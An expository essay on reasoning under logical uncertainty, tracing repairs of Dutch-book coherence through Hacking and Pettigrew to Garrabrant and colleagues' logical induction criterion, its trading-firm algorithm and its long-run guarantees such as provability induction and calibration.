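Ian Hacking proposed a more general repair in 1967. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses in every possible world, and Hacking argued that a world should count as possible if the person betting has not yet ruled it out by observation or reasoning. These worlds resemble Collin's scenarios. In 1870 a reader of Mersenne had not ruled out a world where 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime, and in that world her ticket would have paid. Once she learned that the number was composite, she would have had to stop buying such tickets.

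Pettigrew develops this into a theory of how to learn logical facts. Suppose someone has credences in A, B and C, and C is the statement "A or B", but she has not noticed this. All eight ways of assigning truth or falsehood to the three statements are possible for her, so any credences are acceptable, even if she is surer of A than of C. When she notices what C means, she rules out four of the eight assignments. Her credence in C must now be at least as high as each of her credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum.

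Suppose she then gives credence 2/12 to the world where A and B are both true, 1/12 to the world where only A is true, 6/12 to the world where only B is true, and 3/12 to the world where neither is. Her credence in A is 25%, and her credence in B is about 67%. If she learns from a proof that A and B cannot both be true, she removes the first world and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Her credence in A falls to 10% and her credence in B to 60%. Pettigrew shows that anyone who plans to update differently is open to a Dutch book in the worlds that are possible for her.

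Pettigrew can still criticise a lazy reasoner, even though she has ruled out so little. He uses a theorem that Good published in 1967, which implies that free information never makes a person expect worse decisions from herself, and sometimes makes her expect better ones. Suppose there is a $10 prize for saying correctly whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd. A reasoner can expect $5 if she guesses and $10 if she calculates the digit, so she should calculate it if that costs her less than $5, and we can criticise her if she doesn't. This answers Savage's complaint about calculations that cost more than the prize, and explains why an agent that could reason at no cost ought to be logically omniscient. A real agent may find the rule hard to apply, because estimating a calculation's cost and benefit can also take a good deal of reasoning.

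A critic might say that the old problem has returned, because people must now be certain of whatever is true in all the worlds they have not ruled out. Pettigrew replies that nobody can rule out every world where a statement is false without realising it. A sudoku puzzle makes me doubt this. Each printed digit rules out some ways of filling the grid, as does each rule about rows, columns and boxes, and in a well-made puzzle only one way is left. Someone who has read the digits and understood every rule has apparently ruled out all the others, but she still doesn't know what goes in the middle square. Pettigrew could say that she hasn't ruled out a grid until she has checked it against all the digits and rules at once. But then we need to know more about how people rule out worlds, which he leaves to others.

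In 2004, Haim Gaifman modeled the limits of a person's reasoning by restricting her to a limited set of sentences. She has to respect only the logical relations she can establish within that set. If proving that A implies B requires a sentence outside the set, she is allowed to be more confident in A than in B. This makes the demands on her manageable, but they depend on the choice of set, and adding one sentence can make acceptable credences unacceptable.

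Other models keep all the sentences and include impossible worlds, which philosophers also use for counterpossibles. The difficulty is deciding which ones to include. If we include every assignment of truth and falsehood, any credences are acceptable. But if we include only worlds that make PA's axioms and the basic laws of logic true, and exclude those that break an obvious rule by making A and "if A then B" true but B false, we are back to omniscience. Every theorem follows from the axioms and laws by repeated use of that rule, so it is true in all the remaining worlds.

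*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang 2020) constructs impossible worlds from a systematic way of describing what a world contains. Suppose the only word in the language is "red". The four simplest descriptions specify whether something is red and whether something is not red. The description on which neither exists is impossible, because standard logic assumes that something exists. More detailed descriptions specify which combinations of two or more things exist. A reasoner can spread credence over all the descriptions at one level of detail and withdraw it from the impossible ones as she finds them. In richer languages, no program can decide for every description whether it is possible. The number of descriptions also grows explosively with the level of detail. Even when "red" is the only word, Huang's counting rule gives 256 at the second level and about 10¹⁵⁴ at the third.

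These repairs allow mathematical doubt but give little guidance on how much is reasonable. Someone who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi could be 99% sure that it is odd without breaking any of Hacking's, Garber's or Pettigrew's rules. If she were equally sure that each of a thousand uncalculated digits was odd, she would probably be wrong in about half the cases.

### Random theories

Computer scientists wanted programs that would produce particular credences. In 2012 Abram Demski proposed building a theory at random. We start with Peano arithmetic and draw random sentences, with shorter ones more likely. We add each sentence if it is consistent with the theory so far, and otherwise discard it. If we continue forever, we end up with a complete theory. The credence in a sentence is the probability that it ends up in this theory.

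These credences are coherent, because every theory the process can build is consistent and contains PA. They give higher probability to simple general statements, which are short and so tend to come up early, before anything in the theory rules them out. Since no program can decide whether sentences are consistent with PA, Demski's credences are not computable, but a program can approach them by searching through longer and longer proofs.

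Demski's process does not satisfy the Gaifman condition. PA does not refute the denial of Goodstein's theorem, so the process has some chance of drawing that denial and adding it. The credence in the theorem therefore stays below 1 forever, even though every case of it has credence 1. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) looked for a prior, or set of starting credences, that would avoid this sort of result and let a reasoner confirm general statements. Under the Gaifman condition, someone who keeps seeing black ravens can approach certainty that all ravens are black, as long as her initial credence was above 0. They showed that priors with all the properties they wanted exist. But if such a prior gives PA probability 1, it gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic, and no program can approach it even in the limit. Demski could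 offer an approximation because he did not require the condition.

For a bounded reasoner, however, approaching coherent credences in the limit is a weak guarantee. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) point out in *Inductive Coherence* that a program can assign any credence to the output of a long computation until the computation finishes, then switch to 0 or 1, and still be coherent in the limit. For example, it could assign 99% credence to the 87,653rd digit being odd until it had calculated the digit, and by then nobody would need its estimate.

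### Noticing patterns before finding proofs

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore looked for conditions that apply before the computations finish. They consider an algorithm that revises its credences in stages, along with a second program that quickly writes out a list of sentences, one for each stage. "Quickly" means in polynomial time. They call the algorithm inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

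1. Its credence in a plain contradiction approaches 0.
2. If each sentence on the list provably implies the next, its credence at stage n in the nth sentence settles down to some value.
3. If there are three such lists, and for every n PA proves that exactly one of the three nth sentences is true, its credences at stage n in those three sentences approach a total of 1.

These conditions also imply that if a program can quickly write out a list of theorems, the algorithm's credence at stage n in the nth theorem approaches 1, even if the proofs grow far too long for it to have found. For example, each program in a series might scramble a number many times and then double the result, with the number of rounds growing too fast for the algorithm to keep up. The claims that these programs output even numbers are easy to write down and all provable, so an inductively coherent algorithm must eventually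 give the nth claim a high credence at stage n, without waiting for the program to finish. Similarly, if each sentence in one list is provably equivalent to the matching sentence in another, the algorithm's credences in the two must converge.

The guarantee is about stages, and a single stage may take an enormous amount of computation. Garrabrant and colleagues show how to build an inductively coherent algorithm by changing Demski's process to draw random programs that print lists of sentences, instead of drawing the sentences one at a time. A short program can then add a whole pattern of sentences to the theory at once.

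Inductive coherence still leaves many credences open. For example, PA proves that a remote digit of pi is either odd or even and not both, so the algorithm's credences in the two claims must approach a total of 1. Credences of 99% and 1% meet this condition as well as 50% and 50% do. The three conditions concern logical relations between sentences, not how often sentences of some kind turn out to be true.

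### The first digit of a number too large to compute

A year earlier, Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test*, had approached the problem through frequencies. In their test, a reasoner considers a sequence of numbers that grows extremely fast and, for each number, assigns a credence that its first digit is 1. The first number is 3³, or 27. The second is 3 raised to the power 27, which is 7,625,597,484,987. The third is a tower of that many 3s, each one the exponent of the 3 below it.

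All of them are powers of 3, and the share of powers of 3 that begin with a 1 approaches log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. Among the first twenty, from 3 to 3,486,784,401, six do. A number begins with 1 exactly when the part of its base-10 logarithm after the decimal point is below log₁₀ 2. Multiplying by 3 always adds the same irrational amount to the logarithm, so for successive powers of 3 the parts after the decimal point spread evenly between 0 and 1. The general rule, Benford's law, gives first digit d a share of log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

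Garrabrant and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever know the first digit of the third number. They think the only reasonable credence that this digit is a 1 is about 0.301, and they think the same about the numbers after it. An algorithm passes the Benford test if its credences that these numbers begin with a 1 approach that value within a set limit on computing time.

A programmer could pass the test by writing 0.301 into the program, so Garrabrant and colleagues also define a general version. It covers every list of provable or refutable sentences whose truth values look like tosses of a biased coin. They count as coin-like if, whenever a program picks sentences from the list in advance, the share of true ones among its first m picks differs from the coin's probability p by no more than an amount that shrinks roughly as 1/√m. The allowed difference is larger for longer programs. Real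 coin tosses would almost certainly meet this standard. Nobody had shown that the first digits in the original test do, so Garrabrant and colleagues assume it.

Their algorithm passes the general test by comparing a new sentence with similar ones it has already had time to settle. A naive method would go wrong in deciding which sentences count as similar. The tester who always used base 2 had an excellent record overall, but not among numbers of the form 2ᵖ − 1. The algorithm therefore considers many ways of grouping sentences, each given by a short program, and checks each group against narrower ones. For each credence it might output, it measures how far the share of true sentences in the overlap of two groups differs from that credence, allowing for chance. It then chooses the credence for which the largest such difference, across the narrower groups, is smallest.

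If no short program can predict the first digits better than by their overall frequency, the algorithm's credence approaches that frequency. The proof does not establish how quickly this happens. The algorithm is also far too slow to be useful, because it runs through every pair of short programs for each credence it might output.

The algorithm might also never settle on a credence for a sentence that nobody can prove or refute. Garrabrant and colleagues did not know whether any algorithm could pass the general test and also settle on coherent credences for all sentences. Inductive coherence guarantees that the credences settle coherently, but it does not require the algorithm to assign the right credence to a claim about a first digit.

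## Logical induction: the trading criterion and the algorithm

In September 2016, five months after *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and colleagues published *Logical Induction*, which replaces the separate tests for frequencies and logical relations with a single condition. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices at which anyone can trade with it. The logical induction criterion is roughly that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited money from those prices while risking only a limited amount. A simple strategy could profit without limit from a reasoner that kept giving 99% credence to claims that are true half the time, or from one that kept giving a sentence and its denial credences that add up to more than 1.

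### Shares, prices and proofs

Each sentence of arithmetic has a share, which is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner's credence in a sentence is 0.30, traders can buy or sell its shares at 30 cents each. The reasoner sets new prices every day and can use more computing time each day. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the prices as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. In the spreadsheet their algorithm produces, each column has only finitely many entries above 0.

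The entries have to be explicit because otherwise it is hard to say what a reasoner believes. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, but they would have to count to say whether a long row of 1s adds up to an even number. The spreadsheet records only what the reasoner has concluded so far.

A second program, the deductive process, supplies the proved sentences. By day n it has produced a finite list of them, Dₙ, and it never removes any. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. The deductive process could also be a group of mathematicians adding machine-checked proofs to a shared database. *logical induction incomplete*, a reader's guide to the paper, describes the reasoner as receiving a theorem prover's output and assigning probabilities to whatever the prover has not yet settled.

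To value a share before the deductive process settles its sentence, we consider the ways sentences could turn out true or false. A world is any assignment of true or false to every sentence. We call a world open on day n if it makes everything in Dₙ true and treats "and", "or" and "not" in the normal way. An open world can still be impossible. For example, until the deductive process lists the fact that a digit cannot be both 3 and 7, some open worlds make both claims true. These worlds resemble the ones Hacking and Pettigrew used, but here we know exactly how the reasoner rules them out. A program can use a truth table to check whether a choice of truth values for finitely many sentences is compatible with Dₙ.

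The reasoner doesn't need to know what the sentences mean. We can number the basic sentences of arithmetic and give the reasoner only reports such as "sentence 92,305 or sentence 19,666 is true".

### What a trader may do

A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy for each day n in a number of steps polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that takes the prices through that day and gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy, with a negative number meaning a sale. The formula can combine prices and fractions by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by numbers that are at least 1.

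All these operations are continuous, so a small change in price can't cause a sudden jump in the number of shares traded. This rules out buying one share at any price below 60 cents and selling one at any higher price. But a trader may buy one share at 59 cents or less, sell one at 61 cents or more, and shift gradually from buying to selling in between, trading nothing at exactly 60 cents.

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which a share of "1 + 1 = 2" costs 90 cents, a share of its denial costs 5 cents, and a share of Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, costs 98 cents. A trader buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" and sells three shares of its denial and one of Goldbach's conjecture, for a net cost of $2.47. If the deductive process has not yet proved that 1 + 1 = 2, then in some open worlds the trader's four shares are worthless and it owes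 $3 on the denial and $1 on Goldbach's conjecture, for a total loss of $6.47. After the proof, the trader is ahead by 53 cents in worlds where the conjecture is true and by $1.53 in worlds where it is false.

A trader can make money without estimating whether any sentence is true. For instance, it can look for sentences whose price differs from that of their double negation, then buy the cheaper of the two and sell the other. Older methods that combine the forecasts of many experts differ in that they require every expert to make a forecast.

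The class of traders is also very wide. In the discussion under Yuan's post, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's five authors, considers the creative leaps mathematicians make when they judge a statement before they can prove it. If an efficient procedure produces these leaps, a trader can run it and bet on the results, so the reasoner's credences must eventually be at least as accurate as the procedure's results.

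### When a trader exploits the prices

A trader's net worth in a world is its cash plus the value of its shares in that world, minus what it owes on shares it has sold. The trader exploits the prices if its net worth, taken over every day and every world open on that day, has a lower bound but no upper bound. The logical induction criterion is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices, and a logical inductor is a sequence of credences that meets this criterion.

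Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. By day 29 the trader has spent $14.50, all of which it could lose in some open world. If the deductive process proves the sentence on day 30, every share the trader owns is worth $1 from then on, and it gains another 50 cents a day. Its worst possible loss was $14.50 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the prices.

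The lower limit rules out gamblers who can seem to beat any market by doubling their stakes after each loss. For example, if sentences are as unpredictable as tosses of a fair coin, the correct price for each is 50 cents. A trader buys one share, buys twice as many after each loss, and returns to one share after a win. If it loses three times and then wins, it has lost $3.50 and gained $4. Each win leaves it 50 cents better off than the previous win did, so its gains have no upper limit. But 20 losses in a row would cost it more than $500,000, and longer losing runs will come, so its losses have no limit either. The trader therefore does not exploit the prices, which is the right result because the prices were correct.

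A trader can exploit the prices of sentences that the deductive process never settles. For example, PA neither proves nor refutes Goodstein's theorem. If the theorem costs 20 cents and its denial costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Exactly one of the two is true in each open world, so the shares are worth $10 in all of them, and the trader can repeat the trade the next day.

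The definition also counts some traders as exploiting the market even though nobody ever pays them. Suppose the price of Goodstein's theorem falls towards 0, and a trader buys one share at 50 cents, one at 25 cents, one at 12.5 cents, and so on. It spends less than $1 in total. Since PA never refutes the theorem, there is always an open world in which every share is worth $1, so the trader's possible net worth has no upper limit. Unlike a trader in a real market, it makes money only in a loose sense. Counting such traders is reasonable only if we already think a reasoner should not become certain that a statement is false when its axioms leave the matter open.

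### Selling sevens in the digits of pi

Unlike Hacking's, Garber's and Pettigrew's rules, the criterion specifies what credence to give a remote digit of pi. Let the nth sentence be the claim that digit number 10ⁿ is a 7. A trader can write this sentence down quickly, but the known ways of finding the digit take at least about 10ⁿ steps. Informal accounts usually use the claim that the nth digit is a 7, which is too easy if taken literally, because a trader with polynomial time on day n can calculate that digit.

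Suppose that on each day n the nth sentence costs 20 cents, although only a tenth of these digits are 7s. A trader sells one share of that day's sentence and waits for the deductive process to settle it. Nine times out of ten, the trader keeps the 20 cents. The other time it pays $1, so it loses 80 cents. Its average gain per sale is 0.9 × $0.20 − 0.1 × $0.80 = $0.10. After 1,000 settled sales, it has received $200 and paid out about $100.

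Waiting limits the risk. Suppose the deductive process settles the nth sentence on day 10ⁿ, and a less patient trader sells a share every day. By day 1,000 it has received $200, but only three of its 1,000 sentences are settled. In some open world all the other 997 digits are 7s, and the trader is about $800 in debt. This possible debt keeps growing, so the trader does not exploit the prices, even though it is right that they are too high.

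The patient trader never has more than one unsettled share, so it never has more than 80 cents at stake. It could still be $4 down if the first five digits it bet on were all 7s. But because it gains 10 cents on average, its total eventually rises and stays up, so the total has a lowest point. The definition requires only that a lower limit exists, and nobody has to know it in advance.

The patient trader also has to detect when a digit is settled, and it may not have time to run the whole deductive process in a day. Garrabrant and colleagues let it rerun the process's earlier computations for a limited number of steps each day. It eventually detects every settled digit this way, though it may do so late.

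This trader would exploit a price that stayed at 20 cents, so a logical inductor's price cannot stay there. To make the strategy continuous, we can have the trader sell nothing at 12 cents or less, a whole share at 14 cents or more, and part of a share in between. Similar traders with narrower margins profit from any price that keeps returning to 11 cents, and others buy when the price is too low. The price of the nth sentence on day n must therefore approach 10 cents. This assumes that 7s make up a tenth of the digits the traders bet on, not just a tenth of all the digits. If the patient trader's waiting times picked out the 7s, it would lose money.

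The same trader defeats a simple method that *logical induction incomplete* mentions. The method gives credence 1 to any statement that has a proof, 0 to any that has a refutation, and 1/2 to everything else. Any program can do this, but one that did would buy the trader's shares at 50 cents each, and the trader would gain an average of 40 cents per share.

This argument is convincing about what happens in the end, but the definition of exploitation ignores how long the trader has to wait. On the schedule above, the patient trader sells its first share on day 1 and learns the result on day 10. It learns the second result on day 10¹⁰, after about 27 million years, and the third on a day whose number has ten billion digits.

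### Combining all the traders into one

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the work, states the main theorem that for any deductive process, there is a computable sequence of credences that satisfies the criterion. This is not obvious, because there are infinitely many traders and some use sophisticated strategies. The proof gives an algorithm that combines the traders into a single "trading firm", then sets prices from which the firm can gain almost nothing.

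The algorithm first needs a list of polynomial-time traders. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists pairs, each consisting of a program and a time limit such as n³ + 5 steps. On day n it runs the program for up to that many steps. If the program has not produced a valid strategy by then, the trader makes no trade that day. Every pair therefore behaves like a polynomial-time trader, and the list includes all such traders.

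The algorithm gives each trader a budget, because otherwise one reckless trader's losses could hide a good trader's gains when all their trades are added up. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5, and in some open world its past trades have lost $3. If today's trade could lose another $8 in that world, the algorithm divides the trade by four, so that it can lose only the remaining $2. The algorithm makes this calculation for all the open worlds and applies the largest reduction. If a trader's past trades have lost its whole budget in any open world, it has to stop trading.

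A budget can also stop a good trader too early. Five early losses would stop the patient seller of 7s if its budget were $1, but not if it were $5. The algorithm has no way to determine which budget a trader needs, so it runs a separate version of each trader for every whole-dollar budget.

The firm then makes all these trades at reduced size, multiplying those of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The reduced budgets add up to $2, so the firm can never lose more than that. If any trader exploits the prices, one of its versions has a large enough budget to do so too. The firm receives a fixed fraction of that version's unlimited gain, which is still unlimited, so the firm also exploits the prices.

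The firm contains infinitely many versions of traders, but the algorithm can still compute the firm's trades. The kth trader joins only on day k, so only finitely many traders are active on any day. Once a trader's budget is large enough, increasing it further doesn't change what the trader does, so the algorithm can treat all larger budgets together.

### Finding prices the firm cannot beat

Each day, the algorithm has the firm's strategy, which gives how many shares the firm would buy or sell at any given prices. The algorithm must then choose prices at which the firm cannot gain.

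Garrabrant and colleagues use a rule for adjusting a list of prices. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the firm would buy at the listed prices, or subtracts the number it would sell. Results above 1 become 1, and results below 0 become 0. They admit that adding shares to prices makes no economic sense, but it works. The rule is continuous because the firm's strategy is continuous. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous rule that turns each list of numbers between 0 and 1 into another such list leaves at least one list unchanged.

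The firm cannot make money at prices that the rule leaves unchanged. At these prices, it buys a share only if the price is $1, which is the most a share can be worth, and sells one only if the price is $0, so it receives nothing. For example, if the firm would buy 0.6 − p shares of a sentence at a price of p dollars, the unchanged price is 60 cents, where it buys nothing. If it would buy one share at any price, the unchanged price is $1.

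Such prices need not be fractions that a program can write down exactly, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds prices at which the firm's trades on day n gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. These gains add up to at most $1 over all the days, so the firm's net worth never exceeds $1. The firm therefore does not exploit the prices, and neither does any trader.

These figures limit how much a particular trader can gain before prices change enough to end its gains. The firm's total is at most $1 and its other trades lose at most $2, so one version of one trader can contribute at most $3. If the trader is third on the list and has a budget of $5, the firm scales its trades by 1/256, so the trader itself can gain at most $768. If it is 100th on the list with the same budget, the limit is about 10³² dollars, and a trader that gains 10 cents at a time could make 10³³ successful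 trades without reaching it. Even a program as simple as the seller of 7s might come far later than 100th, so the proof that the price must move gives no useful estimate of when it will.

The search for prices does not use the proved sentences, because it limits the firm's gain in every world, open or not. Proofs affect prices only through the traders' budgets. Suppose the deductive process proves a sentence priced at 60 cents. Traders who now buy it cannot lose money in any open world, so their budgets no longer restrict them. Traders who sell it are certain to lose money, and their budgets eventually force them to stop. The algorithm can then limit the firm's gains only by moving the price towards $1.

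### Why trades must be continuous

If trades didn't have to vary continuously with prices, there might be no prices for the algorithm to find. Gödel's method of self-reference lets us write a sentence that is true exactly if its own price today is below 50 cents. A trader that buys a share of it at any price below 50 cents, and sells one at any other price, gains at least 50 cents whatever the price is. For example, at 40 cents the sentence is true and the trader gains 60 cents by buying, while at 60 cents the sentence is false and the trader gains 60 cents by selling.

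A continuous trader cannot do this. If it buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 cents, it must do neither at some price in between, and the algorithm can choose that price. In effect, traders can read the prices only to a limited precision. Garrabrant and colleagues show that any market needs something like this restriction to have accurate credences about its own prices.

The restriction weakens the traders only slightly. As with the seller of 7s, we can usually replace a sudden switch with a gradual one over a narrow range of prices, and the trader still profits from any error larger than that range.

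### What it costs to run

Suppose the firm's trades on day 10 involve only ten sentences, and the algorithm searches prices in steps of a tenth of a cent. It then has about 10³⁰ lists of prices to try, and must check each one in up to 1,024 worlds. The number of sentences tends to grow as more traders join the firm. Garrabrant and colleagues give no figure for the running time, which they call "underspecified" because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions.

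"Logical Induction" states that "Logical inductors are not intended for practical use." It compares the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, in which an ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis about its observations and gives more weight to simpler ones. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but it has influenced practical methods that combine many forecasters. Logical induction improves on Solomonoff's method by being computable, but only in the sense that a computer with unlimited memory and time could run it.

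Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a practical version might be restricted to a narrow subject and a collection of very fast traders, and use standard numerical methods to find approximately stable prices. They regard it as an open empirical question whether such a program would learn logical patterns well.

We also cannot direct the algorithm to focus on sentences related to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Commenting on Yuan's post, David Corfield objected that the paper promises little about what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture, which he considered among the most interesting parts of the subject. The mathematician Mike Shulman wondered whether the limitation belongs only to this algorithm. If it is fundamental, there may be no way to tell in advance which mathematical statements bear on each other. The algorithm doesn't settle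 this question, because it finds connections only by trying every trader in turn.

### Comparison with the classical betting argument

Yuan describes the criterion as a weaker version of the rule against Dutch books. De Finetti's bookmaker can use any logical fact, however hard to discover, and needs only one set of bets that makes the reasoner lose in every possible world. A trader has to find its bets in polynomial time and keep winning without limit. We judge its risks by the worlds that the deductive process has not ruled out.

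With these changes, a reader of Mersenne who bet that 2⁶⁷ − 1 was prime does not violate the criterion by making that one bet, even though the loss was certain. She would violate it only if she kept making mistakes that some efficient strategy could find and profit from while limiting its risk.

Because of this leniency, the criterion applies only to habits that continue forever and never rules out the credences of a single day. A classical bookmaker can show that credences of 60% in a sentence and 60% in its denial are a mistake. But a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its credences for the first billion days were replaced with nonsense. The criterion also allows a reasoner to have a credence of 99% that the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd and correct it once the digit is known.

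The standard also depends on which traders we allow. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders partly for mathematical convenience. With faster and simpler traders, the same construction would give a reasoner that needs less computation but misses more patterns. They claim only that the criterion captures part of what good reasoning is. I think they are right to limit the claim, since a slower strategy may still exploit credences that no fast strategy can.

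### Variants and implementations up to 2026

The criterion has kept its original form. *Math for AI safety* still defines it in terms of polynomial-time traders with bounded risk and unbounded profit. What people use the market for has varied more. The 2016 paper already pointed out that the sentences need not be mathematical. Some could describe the pixels of a webcam image and others could be arithmetic, so the reasoner would learn to predict both in the same market.

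*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) interprets the criterion as an exact version of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim in economics that prices reflect the available information, so no one can reliably beat the market. It groups logical induction with a later model, the Boundedly Rational Inductive Agent, in which traders bid for the right to make decisions.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies bounded betting to language models. It takes a finite set of statements whose logical relations are known and treats a model's probability of answering "yes" to each one as a price. The same statement can have several prices, because the model may answer differently when the question is reworded or translated. A trader can buy and sell at most one share in total, and the model's exploitability is the largest profit a trader can guarantee in every world. Suppose a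 model gives a statement 70% in one wording and 50% in another. A trader can buy half a share at the lower price and sell half a share at the higher one, for a guaranteed profit of 10 cents. The paper also defines limited classes of traders to measure how much a less capable trader could gain.

This is closer to the classical argument than to logical induction, because it looks for a guaranteed profit from one set of bets. It can therefore be used to score a real model today, unlike the logical induction criterion. But a model could be 99% sure that each of a thousand remote digits of pi was odd, and no trader could guarantee a profit as long as the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. The seller of 7s could easily exploit such a model, but only by waiting for the digits.

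The original algorithm has at least one working implementation, *Logical induction in Python*, a small package whose author put simplicity before efficiency. The user supplies the traders, because listing every program would make even a toy example impractical. In the package's demonstration, the first update assigns credence 1 to the sky being blue and 0 to it being blue or green. The second update swaps these values. The first pair is incoherent, since a blue sky is also blue or green, but the criterion allows any finite number of such mistakes.

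## What logical induction guarantees about reliability

Because a logical inductor may make any finite number of mistakes, the theorems about it concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove them for every sequence of prices that meets the criterion, whichever algorithm produces the prices. In most of the proofs, they suppose that the prices lack some good property, describe an efficient trader that would then make unlimited money at limited risk, and conclude that a logical inductor must have the property. They assume that PA is consistent and that the deductive process eventually supplies every theorem of PA.

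### Prices in the limit

The price of every sentence approaches a limit. If some price instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents, a trader could buy a share whenever the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents each time whether or not the sentence was true. The trader must limit its purchases. If it bought ten times as many shares each time, it would profit from every sale, but its possible losses would have no limit. A trader that never owns more than one share risks at most 40 cents while its gains keep growing, so it exploits the prices, which logical induction rules out.

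The limiting prices are also coherent. They give probability 1 to every theorem of PA and 0 to every sentence PA refutes, and they obey the laws of probability for all the others. If the price of a theorem settled at 90 cents, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, gaining about 10 cents each time. No program can compute coherent credences that give PA probability 1, so a logical inductor can only approach them. Demski's random theories also lead to coherent credences in the limit. For Garrabrant and colleagues, the main appeal of logical induction is that its credences become reasonable earlier.

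### Believing theorems before anyone proves them

Garrabrant and colleagues' central result about these earlier credences is provability induction. Suppose a program lists sentences, taking a number of steps polynomial in n to produce the nth. Then, however long the proofs are, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows if PA proves every sentence on the list, and $0 if PA refutes every one.

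Inductive coherence implies the same thing. PA must prove each case on the list, but it need not prove a general rule behind them. Suppose a program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, but runs so slowly that the deductive process cannot prove what it outputs for input n until day 10ⁿ. For large enough n, a logical inductor still assigns high probability by day n to the claim that the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2.

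The reason is that a trader could exploit the prices if the price of the day's sentence kept falling below 95 cents. The trader would buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, and then look for another sentence priced below 95 cents. It would gain more than 5 cents per purchase and never have more than 95 cents at stake. The same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the list to the formulas that Srinivasa Ramanujan produced, often without proof, and the logical inductor to G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify them. After checking enough of the formulas, Hardy had reason to trust later ones that he could not prove. The comparison is apt, but the theorem assumes that every sentence on the list is provable, and a real source of conjectures may produce a false one after a perfect record.

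Logical inductors also learn how sentences are related. Suppose a program lists groups of seven sentences, and PA proves that exactly three in each group are true, but there is no quick way to tell which three. As n grows, the total of the seven prices for the nth group on day n approaches $3. New proofs may raise some of these prices and lower others, but the total stays close to $3.

### Claims with no visible pattern

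Provability induction doesn't help with remote digits of pi unless someone has an efficient program that lists only true claims about them. For such cases, Garrabrant and colleagues define a kind of apparent randomness. A list of sentences, each of which PA can prove or refute, is pseudorandom with frequency p if every efficient rule that picks infinitely many sentences from the list gets a share of true ones that approaches p. The rule must decide whether to pick the nth sentence on day n, and it may use the market's prices up to that day.

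If a list is pseudorandom in this sense, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches p. Provability induction is the special case where p is 1, because any selection from a list of theorems contains only truths.

A stronger version allows the frequency to vary. Suppose each odd-numbered sentence on a list claims that some remote digit is a 7, and each even-numbered sentence claims that some remote digit is odd. About 30% of the sentences are true, but 30 cents would be a bad price for each, because a program can easily tell the two kinds apart. If nothing else about the digits is predictable, the price must approach 10 cents on odd-numbered days and 50 cents on even-numbered days.

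Ten cents is the right price for a 7 only as long as no efficient method can predict the digits of pi, and the theorem does not rule out such a method. If there were one, some trader would use it, and the prices would have to follow its predictions.

### Calibration and bias

The calibration theorem applies to any efficiently written list of sentences that PA can settle. Suppose we pick out the days on which the price of the day's sentence is between 75 and 85 cents, and there are infinitely many of them. If the share of true sentences among those we picked settles down, it settles somewhere from 75% to 85%. If it never settles, it still keeps coming back to that range, or as close to it as we like. (Sentences priced near the edges of the range count only partly, because traders cannot react sharply to a price.)

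This is weaker than it sounds, because if too few of the sentences a reasoner puts at 80% are true, it can improve its calibration by also putting sentences it is sure of at 80%. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a stronger result about bias, which is the average price of a selection of sentences minus the share of them that are true. The selection can follow any efficient rule that picks infinitely many sentences, including rules that depend on the prices. The bias comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. A reasoner that improved its calibration by adding sure sentences would fail this test if an efficient program could pick those sentences out.

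A logical inductor also improves on the neighbour who never opens the table of digits and answers "50%" to every question, though not for remote digits that look random. Where an efficient rule can separate likely truths from likely falsehoods, a permanent price of 50 cents would be too low for the first group and too high for the second, so the prices must eventually reflect the difference.

### When the answers come late

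A guarantee that holds only "infinitely often" can fail for long periods. To explain why the qualification is needed, Garrabrant and colleagues use a list of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each group has its own digit of pi, too remote for anyone to calculate in time. All the sentences in a group are true if its digit is even and false if it is odd. A reasoner who cannot predict the digits should price every sentence at 50 cents.

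Suppose the group of 1,000 turns out to be true. Then at least 1,000 of the first 1,111 sentences, or 90%, are true, and the reasoner seems to have been far too cautious. If the next group, of 10,000, is false, at most 1,111 of the first 11,111 sentences, or 10%, are true, and she seems to have been far too confident. Although she gave the right credence every time, her average error is near 0 only while it is crossing from one extreme to the other.

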